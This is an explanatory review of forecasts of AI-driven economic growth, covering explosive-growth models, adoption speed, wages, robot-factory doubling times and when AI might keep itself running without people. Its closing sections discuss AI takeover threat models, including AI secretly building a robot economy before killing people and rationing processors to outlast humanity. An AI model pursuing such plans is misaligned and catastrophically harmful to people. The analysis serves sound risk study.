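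Their other calculation doesn't depend on new ideas. It assumes that an AI able to do an average American worker's job costs $15,000 to build, based on the price of computer chips and a rough estimate of how much computation the human brain does. If the economy invests at least a fifth of its income, which is a normal rate, it grows by more than 30% a year. At $100,000 per worker, it would have to invest about three-quarters of its income to grow that fast. The $15,000 also covers only thinking, while the model assumes these workers can do every job in the economy, including manual ones. Adding robots might raise the price a great deal.

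Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. The chance they would give to explosive growth if that automation happened must be higher, unless they consider the automation certain.

Restrepo also lets AI do science but finds no explosion. He treats the growth of computing power as given, so higher output can't speed it up. In his model, output eventually grows faster than computing power because research makes each computation more valuable. He cites a thousandfold increase in the world's computing power between 1980 and 2007, which is about 29% a year. If that continued, and ideas got harder to find at the rate Erdil and Besiroglu assume, output would grow by about 40% a year, which easily meets their definition of explosive growth.

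Jones and Tonetti have a feedback loop too, since automation in their model produces ideas and ideas produce automation. They run it in two versions with the same low elasticity:

- In one, machines keep improving as they have across American business, about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075.
- In the other, machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

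The model is no longer realistic once it predicts infinite income. But the comparison shows that Jones's low forecasts don't come from weak links alone. The slow version assumes that machines will take many decades to learn the remaining tasks, so its 2.5% is not an estimate of the effect of AI that could already do them.

The historical inputs are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks each industry had automated and when, a method they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half that in ChatGPT's answers, their lower bound for how much faster machines improve than people in American business drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

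Coey, responding to an earlier draft, raises a different objection. In the model, new ideas improve productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real firms would aim their research at the most expensive bottleneck. The model also has no stock of digital workers that investment could increase. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), written after its author heard Jones speak, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because the author expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, so that part of the disagreement is about capabilities.

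### How long adoption takes

Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI's transformative effects to take decades, however good the technology is. They distinguish invention from innovation, which turns an invention into a useful product, and from diffusion, the spread of a technology into organisations and daily use. In an example from a review on the legal site Jotwell, a new language model is the invention, a legal research tool built on it is the innovation, and the long process of persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion.

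Electricity is the standard precedent. Aghion and Bunel describe early factories in which one central shaft drove all the machinery, so similar machines had to stand side by side. Owners who only electrified the shaft gained little. The large gains came about thirty years after the invention, when each machine had its own small motor and owners could rearrange the floor. AI would add 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth if it followed the electricity boom of the 1920s, and 0.8 if it followed the computer boom of the late 1990s.

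The precedent doesn't determine when the thirty years begin. Aghion and Bunel count from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, so they expect the gains within a few years. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would put the gains in the 2050s.

People who expect faster change reply that AI could do much of the work of adopting it. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AI that could do most office work could connect itself to a company's records, rewrite the old software, test the result and train the staff. New companies could also start with AI workers and have nothing to reorganise. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that the effects may well be gradual at first, but that this wouldn't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies.

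I think AI could greatly speed up its own adoption where the obstacle is the work involved, but much less where the obstacle is permission. Even if AI could install itself, licensing boards, liability rules, union contracts and nervous patients would still limit its use. Offices might therefore change within a few years, while hospitals might take decades. Physical equipment also takes time to build, although Erdil and Besiroglu find that investment delays of a few years lower their predicted growth only slightly.

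Slow adoption spreads a gain over more years without making it smaller. A thirtyfold increase in output would mean growth of about 12% a year if it took thirty years and 3.5% a year if it took a century. A doubling over thirty years would mean only 2.3% a year. Someone who expects low growth because adoption is slow may therefore agree with the optimists about how large the economy eventually becomes, while someone who expects it because of weak links expects a smaller eventual gain.

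Surveys by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, reported by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, found that about 55% of working-age Americans had used generative AI by August 2025, but that people used it in only about 6% of working hours. Aghion and Bunel report that workers with an AI assistant at one American customer-service company were 14% more productive in the first month and about 25% more productive after three. The speed of adoption also accounts for much of the range in some national forecasts. SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* estimates that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth in countries such as the United States and Britain, depending on whether adoption is slow, medium or fast.

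The evidence on jobs up to early 2026, which Karger and colleagues review, is mixed. In the American occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% relative to others after generative AI spread. Danish data show a similar decline, but it isn't clearly linked to whether a worker's employer had adopted AI. Wages in exposed sectors have not fallen, and the overall mix of occupations has been stable. These findings concern systems far weaker than AI that could do most work, so they provide little evidence about which elasticity is right.

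### Wages, ownership and harm

The worked example also shows how income is divided. If markets are competitive, each worker earns what one more unit of their work would add to output. Every row below except the first has 100 units of machine work.

| Case | Output | Wage for the human task | Human share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI (M = 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Elasticity 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 99% |
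| Elasticity 2 | 30.25 | 2.75 | 9% |
| Machines can do both tasks | 50.5 | 0.5 | 1% |

With weak links, wages almost quadruple for people who do the tasks that machines can't do, and the owners of the machines receive 1% of income because their product has become so abundant. If other people used to do the machine tasks, the price of a unit of their work falls from 0.5 to 0.0002. They would earn about 1.9, nearly four times their old wage, if they could all move to the human task. If they couldn't, for example because a 55-year-old accountant can't easily retrain as a nurse, half the workforce would lose almost all its income in an economy that had doubled in size.

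At an elasticity of 2, wages rise more than fivefold, but nine-tenths of income goes to the owners of the machines. Nobody needs to become poorer in this scenario. The harm would come mainly from inequality and the political influence that concentrated wealth could buy.

Full automation produces the highest output but the lowest wages. If AI reaches the weak-link stage and then learns the human task too, output rises from 1.98 to 50.5, while the wage falls by about three-quarters, from 1.96 to 0.5. The wage falls because workers lose the premium they earned as the only ones who could do an essential task. Restrepo finds the same pattern. If computing power limits automation, wages change gradually and workers have time to move, but if AI's abilities are the limit and computing power is plentiful, firms automate each task as soon as they can and wages can drop suddenly.

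Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn no less than they did before AI. A competitive economy couldn't pay them less, because they could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. Individual workers could still earn less, and Restrepo says the argument fails if production also needs something scarce, such as land or energy, because people in the zone would have to outbid AI companies for it. Restrepo thinks the possible loss is limited, partly because AI would also expand the supply of energy and usable land. The economist Anton Korinek is more pessimistic. Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Korinek describes productivity growth of more than 18% a year alongside collapsing wages, unless governments redistribute the gains.

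Redistribution would take only a small share of output in such an economy. In the example with full automation, 1% of output equals everyone's combined wages before AI. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource like land. The difficulty is political, because people whose work nobody needs can't put pressure on anyone by going on strike. Among the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed, 72% supported retraining workers for an economy with AI and 37% supported a universal basic income. Retraining makes sense when weak links leave well-paid human tasks to train for, but it would do very little once machines could do those tasks too.

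AI could do harm even if the lowest growth estimates are right. Acemoglu thinks slightly higher productivity would most plausibly come with a fall in labour's share of income, and a gain of 0.07 percentage points a year would leave very little to compensate the people who lose out.

Weak links can also make an economy easier to damage. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that they delay the benefits of AI but may make the risks arrive sooner, since someone who uses AI to break one essential link, for instance by hacking the financial system, can do enormous damage. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, multiplying one input by a hundred raises output by 98%, whereas losing 90% of it cuts output by 82%. At an elasticity of 2, the same loss would cut output by 57%. In practice people would ration, repair and find substitutes, so the damage would shrink with time. But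 an economist who expects little growth from AI because every task is essential also has reason to worry more about an attack on one of them.

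## How AI could expand physical production

In models of explosive growth, an economy can buy more workers, but the $15,000 digital worker in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation can't do physical work without machines. Those machines, and the factories that make them, have to be built. An *industrial explosion* is accelerating physical growth in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots. Its speed is usually stated as a *doubling time*, the time a quantity, such as the number of robots, takes to double.

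Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide AI's expansion of physical production into three stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. AI first directs human workers, then runs factories that need no workers, and eventually builds much smaller machines that multiply faster. They assume that there is plenty of AI that thinks as well as the best humans and that people don't hold the expansion back.

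### AI directing human workers

In the first stage, people still do the physical work and AI tells them how. A bricklayer might wear a phone with a camera while an AI system watches, corrects mistakes and schedules the next delivery. This needs no new robots, so it could begin as soon as the AI is good enough. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three factors to estimate that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold.

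| Factor | Gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2× | American labourers earn $13 to $26 an hour, and the very best workers in mostly manual jobs produce 1.6 to 1.9 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3× | Firms two standard deviations above the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive |
| More manual workers | 2× | A guess about how many displaced office workers would take manual jobs |

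The product is twelve, which they round down. The first two factors are supported by data, but the data show how much workers and firms differ today, not how much the weaker ones would improve if an AI instructed them. The two factors also overlap, since some firms are productive partly because they hire good workers.

Commenters on the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* also pointed out that manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, so there may not be enough office workers to double the manual workforce. Steel mills, chemical plants and most mines already run day and night, and better instructions wouldn't get ten times as much steel out of the same furnace. However, workers in poor countries are further behind best practice, and Davidson agreed that the estimate may be too low for them. A tenfold increase seems plausible for work limited by skill and organisation,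 but much too high for anything limited by materials.

### Factories that copy themselves

Robots replace the human workers in the second stage. A network of factories can copy itself even if no single robot can, because some factories make motors, others make the machine tools that cut the parts for motors, and so on. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that the robots and factories would at first double about once a year.

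One way to estimate how fast AI could expand physical production is to compare what manufacturers produce with what they own. According to official statistics, American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using buildings and equipment worth $5.4 trillion. At that rate, if they had produced only new buildings and equipment, they would have doubled their stock in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar guess that AI management would make this two to four times as fast, so the doubling would take a year or less.

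The other way is to ask how soon a humanoid robot would earn its own price:

1. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night does three times as much, and good direction doubles that again, so its work is worth $240,000.
2. A humanoid costs roughly $100,000 to build, so it pays for itself in five months.
3. Doubling that fast would mean putting up new factories in weeks, and recovering their cost in months instead of ten years. Allowing for this raises the doubling time to between one and two years.
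4. If half the cost of a robot now pays for human thinking that AI could do almost for free, the time halves again, to about a year or less.

Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this second method because it values a robot's work at today's wages, which would probably fall as robots became common. Their appendix also concludes that the first doublings would take "a few years", so the one-year figure is only a rough guide. In reply to a forum reader, Davidson acknowledged that the analysis implicitly assumes that all output is reinvested. If people kept consuming about 80% of output, as they do now, each doubling would take five times as long.

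Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling time to shrink as robots become cheaper to make. They have no reliable data on how quickly robot costs would fall, so they use figures from other industries, where production typically had to double between one and ten times before costs halved. For robots, they use a range of one to five doublings, and they assume that halving the cost would also halve the doubling time.

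### Much smaller machines

In the third stage, very small machines build larger things. This would require some form of nanotechnology, and experts disagree about whether that is feasible. Small objects have more surface area for their weight, so they can take in materials faster. An engineer commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a later series of posts, estimated that a machine shop at one-fifth of normal size could copy itself in about five weeks, because most industrial processes speed up as they shrink.

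Davidson and Hadshar base their doubling times of days or weeks on animals. Fruit flies can double in number within days and rats in about six weeks. Bacteria are faster still, but Davidson and Hadshar exclude them as too simple to build a modern economy.

They also check the result against the limit set by energy. Five percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 10¹⁴ robots as efficient as human bodies, which use 100 watts. That is about a billion times the number of humanoid robots built so far. Extending the cost trends over a billionfold increase gives a final doubling time of a few days on cautious assumptions, a few hours on moderate ones, and less than a second on aggressive ones. The last figure is absurd, which suggests that these trends shouldn't be extended so far.

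Animal rates may overstate or understate how fast machines could multiply. Davidson and Hadshar called them an upper bound, but Davidson withdrew this when a reader asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible design. Machines might multiply faster than fruit flies, or more slowly because they have to do far more than a fruit fly does. Another reader pointed out that animals eat ready-made organic molecules while industry has to smelt rock, and estimated the energy needed at around 1 megajoule per kilogram for animals and 100 for industry.

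Davidson answered that duckweed makes its own food from sunlight and still doubles within days. The reader replied that duckweed absorbs dissolved minerals and carbon dioxide, and doesn't have to build a stem or trunk. Fast growth remains possible for small machines that build themselves from air and water, but the exchange gives little reason to expect it from machines made of metal.

### What input-output tables imply

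Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, made a later estimate of the second stage using much more detailed data. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) starts from *input-output tables*, which record what each industry buys from the others. The American tables for 2017 cover about 400 industries, and companion tables show how much equipment each industry holds and how fast it wears out. Binder sets out the full calculation in the series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026).

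An invented economy that produces only steel and machines shows how to calculate a growth rate from such figures. In a year, one machine can make either two tonnes of steel or one new machine. Each new machine contains a tonne of steel, and a tenth of all machines wear out annually. Out of 150 machines, 50 must make steel for the other 100, which build 100 new machines a year. Fifteen of these replace worn-out machines and the other 85 add to the stock, which therefore grows at a rate of 57% a year. If new machines start work at once, the stock doubles in about 15 months.

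For 400 industries, the same reasoning becomes

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*,

where *x* is the list of what each industry produces. *A* gives the goods that industries use up per dollar of output, *D* the replacements for worn-out equipment, *B* the equipment they need to hold, and *g* the growth rate. There is no term for consumption because every product goes back into production. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the largest possible *g* and the mix of industries that achieves it.

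The calculation, like the models of explosive growth, works only if labour is free or the economy can manufacture its workers. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if machines did no research.

With free labour and factories used as they are now, Binder gets a growth rate of 0.61 a year, or a doubling every 1.1 years. The table below adds the costs and delays one at a time, and each row includes those above it.

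| Included in the estimate | Doubling time, factories used as today | Doubling time, factories running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Delays in building and delivery | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Some output consumed | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Annual doubling is therefore roughly the rate for an economy that runs its factories day and night and consumes almost nothing. The result doesn't depend much on the price of robots. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time in the second row rises from 1.2 years to 2.1. The result isn't specific to America either. The free-labour figure averages 1.3 years across 16 rich countries, and the slowest is Germany at 1.8.

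Today's economy would need time to reach this speed because it makes too few of the goods used to produce other goods. Machinery is about 1% of American output but would be 17% in the mix that grows fastest. In the second post of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the shift to that mix and finds that if half of output is invested and new capacity takes six months to come into use, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later.

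The third post, also by Binder, instead estimates doubling times of four to eight months for factories designed around cheap robot labour. Such an economy could do without offices and build less durable equipment, since making a machine to last thirty years is wasteful when the economy doubles every year. It could also return to older methods that used more workers and less machinery, such as those of a 1947 steel mill.

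Binder's estimate is better supported than Davidson and Hadshar's because it tracks every industry that a robot factory depends on. Both estimates come to about a year, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because Binder suggested Davidson and Hadshar's first method, and both calculations divide what American industry owns by what it produces.

### How fast robot production is growing now

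The research group Epoch AI studied robots and their parts in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). The study estimated how many robots of five kinds the world made in 2025 and how quickly annual production had been doubling since 2022.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of annual production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
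| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The average is about three years, but it gives equal weight to five very different trends. Denain and Rivière distrust the six-month figure for humanoids because production started from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity.

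The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A simple humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about three million a year. If all of them went into humanoids, that would be enough for 500,000 robots a year, about thirty times as many as are made now. But more dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs.

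Going from 50,000 robots to a billion is a 20,000-fold increase, or 14.3 doublings, since 2^14.3 is about 20,000. The time this takes depends almost entirely on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Years from 50,000 to a billion robots |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 43 |
| 1 year | 14 |
| 1 year at first, halving after every three doublings | 5.8 |
| 3 months | 3.6 |

The third row uses Davidson and Hadshar's idea that robots get cheaper as their numbers grow. If the doubling time halved after every doubling, the total would be two years. If it halved after every five doublings, the total would be 8.6 years. Different assumptions about cost trends in an industry that hardly exists can therefore change the total fourfold. At a constant 500,000 robots a year, a billion would take 2,000 years, so none of the scenarios in these rows is possible unless the supply of reducers grows too.

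Denain and Rivière expect the supply of reducers to grow if demand does, because making them doesn't require the clean rooms or extreme precision that computer chips do. If robots suddenly became useful enough at the end of 2027 for demand to be almost unlimited, they think the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Reaching 10 million would take about twenty factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

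These figures are consistent with Binder's. The three-year average reflects what people buy now, when most robots can do very little, and Denain and Rivière mostly set aside the possibility of robots building robots, whereas Binder describes an economy in which robots do everything. Binder's model has about 20 million robots four years after full automation, which is roughly compatible with Denain and Rivière's higher figures. Much of the early growth would come from converting existing industry. A humanoid needs many of the same kinds of parts as a car, and the world already makes tens of millions of cars a year, so the first several doublings could happen before robots start building other robots.

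### Obstacles to fast growth

**Factory construction.** New factories can open in six to nine months in China but take two years or more in most Western countries, according to Denain and Rivière. An economy could still double every year despite these delays, because as it grows it can start more factories each year than the year before. But delays do slow growth, since materials in a half-built factory produce nothing. If factories run day and night, an average two-year wait before buildings come into use lengthens Binder's doubling time from about 10 months to 17.

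**Mines.** A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that a new mine typically takes more than a decade of exploration and study, then about two years of planning and permits, and 2.6 years of construction. Davidson replied that if robots doubled every year, they could open eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before. This addresses construction time but not exploration, which matters if known deposits run out.

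Iron and aluminium are plentiful, but copper is scarcer. Binder estimates that doubling the world's stock of buildings and equipment would take another 800 million tonnes of copper, out of known reserves of 980 million. Later doublings could draw on lower-grade deposits and use aluminium wiring in place of copper. Mining is about 1% of economic output, so even a large rise in its cost would slow growth only slightly.

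**Energy.** Oil is a more serious limit, because reserves would be largely gone by the time the economy had quadrupled. Coal would last longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. Using solar panels and batteries instead raises Binder's doubling time from about 10 months to 18, even at the prices expected for 2030.

The time solar panels take to generate the energy that went into them also limits how fast a solar-powered economy can grow. In the fourth post of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder puts this time at 1.57 years for current technology. The maximum growth rate is then 1/1.57, or 0.64 a year, so the economy could double every 1.1 years if all the energy went into new panels and the equipment around them.

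Binder thinks thin plastic solar panels designed to last one year instead of twenty-five could cut the doubling time for energy to between ten days and a month. The design relies on solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale, and on a battery catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. At that speed, energy would no longer be the tightest limit on growth. Binder suggests robots and chips might be instead, because their supply chains are much longer.

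**Permits.** Regulation could slow everything, and the estimates treat it very differently. According to Forethought's summary of a podcast interview with Binder, output would double annually even under heavy regulation, but Binder's estimate of four to eight months assumes that regulatory delays disappear. Binder argues that bans wouldn't last, since any country that allowed robot factories would soon be far richer than those that didn't. This is a persuasive reason to doubt that a worldwide ban would be permanent, but a few years of local objections and safety inspections would be enough to make a forecast of annual doubling wrong. According to the note that accompanied *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum, Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little information about how likely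 it is.

**Dexterity and repair.** Robots still handle unfamiliar objects badly, and replacing a worn bearing in an old pump is harder than fitting a part on an assembly line. Binder blames the control software more than the hardware. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with simple two-pronged hooks, which suggests that good control can make up for limited hardware. If people still had to do one task in twenty, those freed from other work could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short.

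That answer is good for tasks that most people can learn quickly, but less convincing for specialised repairs, such as work on the machines that print computer chips. A commenter on the first post of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought chip production could be the main bottleneck. Binder doubted this because chips are a small part of the equipment needed, but had not investigated it in detail.

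### Why fast growth matters for harm

Military power depends heavily on industry. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start makes four times as much as its rival, as Binder points out, and doesn't need a large population to do so. If output doubles every three years, the same head start means making only 1.6 times as much. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and William MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to build advanced AI and still win the industrial one. A rival with nuclear weapons could retaliate however large the industrial gap became, and might be tempted to attack before it widened.

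Fast growth could also do great environmental damage without anyone intending it. The world uses about 18 terawatts of power. Binder's thin panels would produce about 6,000 terawatts if they covered all the land on Earth, so meeting demand with them would leave no room for farms or forests after only a little over eight doublings of current energy use. Davidson and Hadshar's 10¹⁴ robots would need 10,000 terawatts, more than those panels could supply. Growth would presumably slow well before then, but competing countries might each be reluctant to slow down first.

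Robot labour would also reduce the need for human cooperation. Governments have always needed people as taxpayers and soldiers, and Binder argues that this has helped to keep them accountable. Rulers who live off oil revenue can already ignore their citizens, and automated industry could put every government in that position. During the 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, officers could refuse to attack the crowds, but the plotters would not have needed those officers if they had had armed drones from an automated factory. An AI system trying to take control today would depend on millions of people to mine, build and repair things for it, and robot labour would reduce that dependence too. Davidson and Hadshar note that many routes to takeover require new physical infrastructure, so faster construction could bring a takeover sooner.

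## When AI could keep itself running without people

An AI system that relied on people to run its power plants and chip factories would destroy itself by killing them. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, uses the term *self-sufficient AI* for AI that would not depend on people in this way. Cotra defined it in a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power supply and robots that support them, that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if everyone suddenly died.

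Just to stay switched on, AI systems would have to constantly repair and replace equipment. To multiply, they might start by compressing their software to fit more copies on the same chips. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips, and build the data centres and power stations to run them. Over longer periods they would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran out and cope with solar storms and their own pollution.

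To keep itself running without people, AI would need the right machinery as well as the capability. An AI that could run a power station perfectly might still fail if people had always done the maintenance and it had no robots to take over. Cotra considers this requirement an advantage for forecasting, since she expects the AI industry to automate itself within a couple of years of the technology being good enough. AI companies are lightly regulated and keen on new technology, and they could enter their suppliers' business if the suppliers moved too slowly. Automation that fast seems plausible for chip design, but less so for mines and electricity grids, which have safety regulators and decades-old equipment.

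### Why an AI would need people

An earlier essay from the research group AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself. Power plants need human operators and a steady supply of spare parts. AI processors last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes experienced engineers. An AI might work out how to do all this, but it couldn't be confident of succeeding without practice, and people would notice it practising chipmaking much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals.

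One reader complained that the essay did not try to solve the problem from the AI's side. An obvious partial solution is to ration existing processors. Suppose an AI ran 1% of its processors at a time and stored the rest. If each lasted six years in use and didn't decay in storage, the supply would last 600 years. Real circuit boards do decay, and the AI would still have to maintain its power and cooling, but it might have decades to learn how to make chips. AI could therefore meet Cotra's definition before anyone had automated a chip factory, provided it had enough robots to keep a small site running and gradually build whatever else it needed.

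An AI's dependence on people protects them only if the AI cares about its own future. Even then, it might take over while it still needed their labour. In one scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI systems rule over people while secretly building a robot economy, and kill them only once it is built.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

The grades of adequacy, parity and supremacy also come from Cotra. The table applies them to AI research and to AI production, which includes everything from mines to data centres.

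| Grade | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy: output without people is above zero | AI agents working alone make some progress, however slowly and wastefully | Machines working alone make at least some chips, robots and electricity |
| Parity: removing the AI would hurt more than removing the people | AI does the work of millions of researchers, though people are still better at some important tasks | Losing the AI would cut output by more than losing every miner, technician and engineer |
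| Supremacy: removing the people raises output | Human researchers only slow the work down | People get in the way at every physical step |

In her 2026 post on these grades, Planned Obsolescence's Cotra wrote that she wouldn't be totally shocked if AI research had already reached adequacy. She expected it within a couple of years at most, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. She expected production to follow because the resulting AI could learn physical skills from far less data, leaving mostly the work of installing it and building enough robots. Her January forecasts for AI abilities soon looked too cautious. The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026) notes that by March she had published a post saying she had underestimated AI again.

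It is hard to tell when AI reaches adequacy in research, because no company would hand its research to agents that could barely do it. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. The lowest ratings are the most informative about adequacy, because one essential task that AI can't do at all would eventually stop the rest.

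Adequate production falls slightly short of self-sufficiency. Machines that can make a few chips but wear out faster than they can replace themselves meet the standard for adequate production, but they would eventually all stop working. In Binder's model of industrial growth, self-sufficiency means that the growth rate *g* can stay above zero when machines supply all the labour. Supremacy is far beyond self-sufficiency. Cotra thinks that by then every country would depend on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to.

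### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in 2026, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

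Lee has said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, so much of the disagreement is about how long it takes to turn capable AI into working machinery. Lee expects that step to be slow, partly because of the example of Starship, a company whose wheeled robots deliver lunch at four miles an hour. Six years before the debate, he saw them working well on a university campus and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still far from everywhere, even though the hardware needed no breakthrough. Lee expects it to take ten to twenty years to get from the first fully capable humanoid to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones. Cotra thinks an AI population could manage with millions of bodies, which would take less time to build.

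Cotra suspects that the humanoid robots factories already make are of little use mainly because the AI controlling them isn't good enough. If so, better AI would make many existing robots useful at once. Lee thinks that their hardware isn't good enough either.

Remote control is a good way to separate the two explanations, because a person does the robot's thinking. If a skilled operator can't do a task through the robot, the problem is its body or its controls. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks writes that operators can't feel force at the robot's wrists and can do little with its fingers except open and close them. He puts their precision at perhaps one to three centimetres, which is enough to fold towels but not to plug in a cable.

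More recent evidence suggests that AI's limited ability to control robots is also an obstacle, but a shrinking one. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* reports that humanoids trained in simulation can perform impressive gymnastics but then fall over an unexpected kerb. It also reports that OpenAI's Astra, a language model not designed for physical work, can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm.

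**Hands.** Lee considers the human hand the hardest part to copy, because it combines precise movement with many touch sensors. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. He also argues that companies can't teach robots dexterity from videos, because videos contain no information about touch. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the common reply that robot hands might make up for poor touch with other sensors, as self-driving cars use radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) to make up for having poorer vision than people.

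Reports from late 2026 disagree about how good the best robot hands are. Hindustan Times reports that they match or surpass human hands in dexterity but not in sensitivity. Bloomberg, as relayed in October by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, found that even the most advanced hands struggle with shoelaces and keys. The two may differ because the first describes how well the fingers move and the second whether the hands can finish a task. *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof* (Wang, 2026) reports that Chinese competition is driving down prices but that developers have yet to prove the hands can do factory work reliably at a competitive cost.

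Self-sufficient AI wouldn't need hands as good as ours. Brooks judges humanoids by whether they can do everything a person can, including cleaning peanut butter off their own hands, because that is what the manufacturers promise. That particular task wouldn't arise in an AI economy. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after someone had fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs. But the robots would still have to repair each other, which involves handling small screws and thin wires.

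A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut. Lee worries that a robot might have to go back to the factory every week for problems such as a worn-out elbow motor. He accepts that costs fall predictably once production starts, but thinks reliability is much harder to forecast. For example, Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and nobody could say how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

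Durability determines whether a population of robots can survive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that making a robot, along with its share of the mines, factories and power stations, takes three months of one robot's work. A robot that lasted two years could make eight others, but one that lasted two months couldn't replace itself, and a population of such robots would die out however intelligent they were. Ease of repair may matter more than lifespan, because a robot with a worn-out motor can keep working if another robot can replace the motor in ten minutes.

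Manufacturers are trying to make robots more durable. Hindustan Times reports that the robot maker Reflex wants the wires in its machines to survive at least 20 million bends. At one bend every two seconds, 20 million bends would take about fifteen months of non-stop work.

Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

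Cotra replies that companies would profit from automating this work, so they would train AI on it while the experts were still there. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error. This second argument depends on how long each trial takes. A wafer spends roughly three months in an advanced factory, so an AI that learned only from finished chips would get about four rounds of trials a year. It could learn faster from measurements taken during production, or start with older, simpler chips.

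Lee wonders whether automation would be very profitable, since he assumes that most routine work in these factories is already automated and that people mainly fix things. He is only partly right about the routine work. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging* reports that people still unpack products and move materials between floors, and that in older factories they push wafers on carts. Demand for memory chips is so high that manufacturers want robots to take over these jobs.

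Companies are starting to automate repairs as well. Samsung formed a permanent team for factory robots in September 2026, and equipment maintenance is likely to be its first target, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants*. The work is at an early stage because parts are in different places on each type of machine, and Samsung has to standardise the procedures before robots can follow them. Standardising them would also record some of Lee's unwritten knowledge, which supports Cotra's first reply.

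Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job, hire a person for the rest, and expand the operation. The remaining tasks would be scattered around the world, in mines, forests and crawl spaces and up telephone poles, and people would have to be on site to do them.

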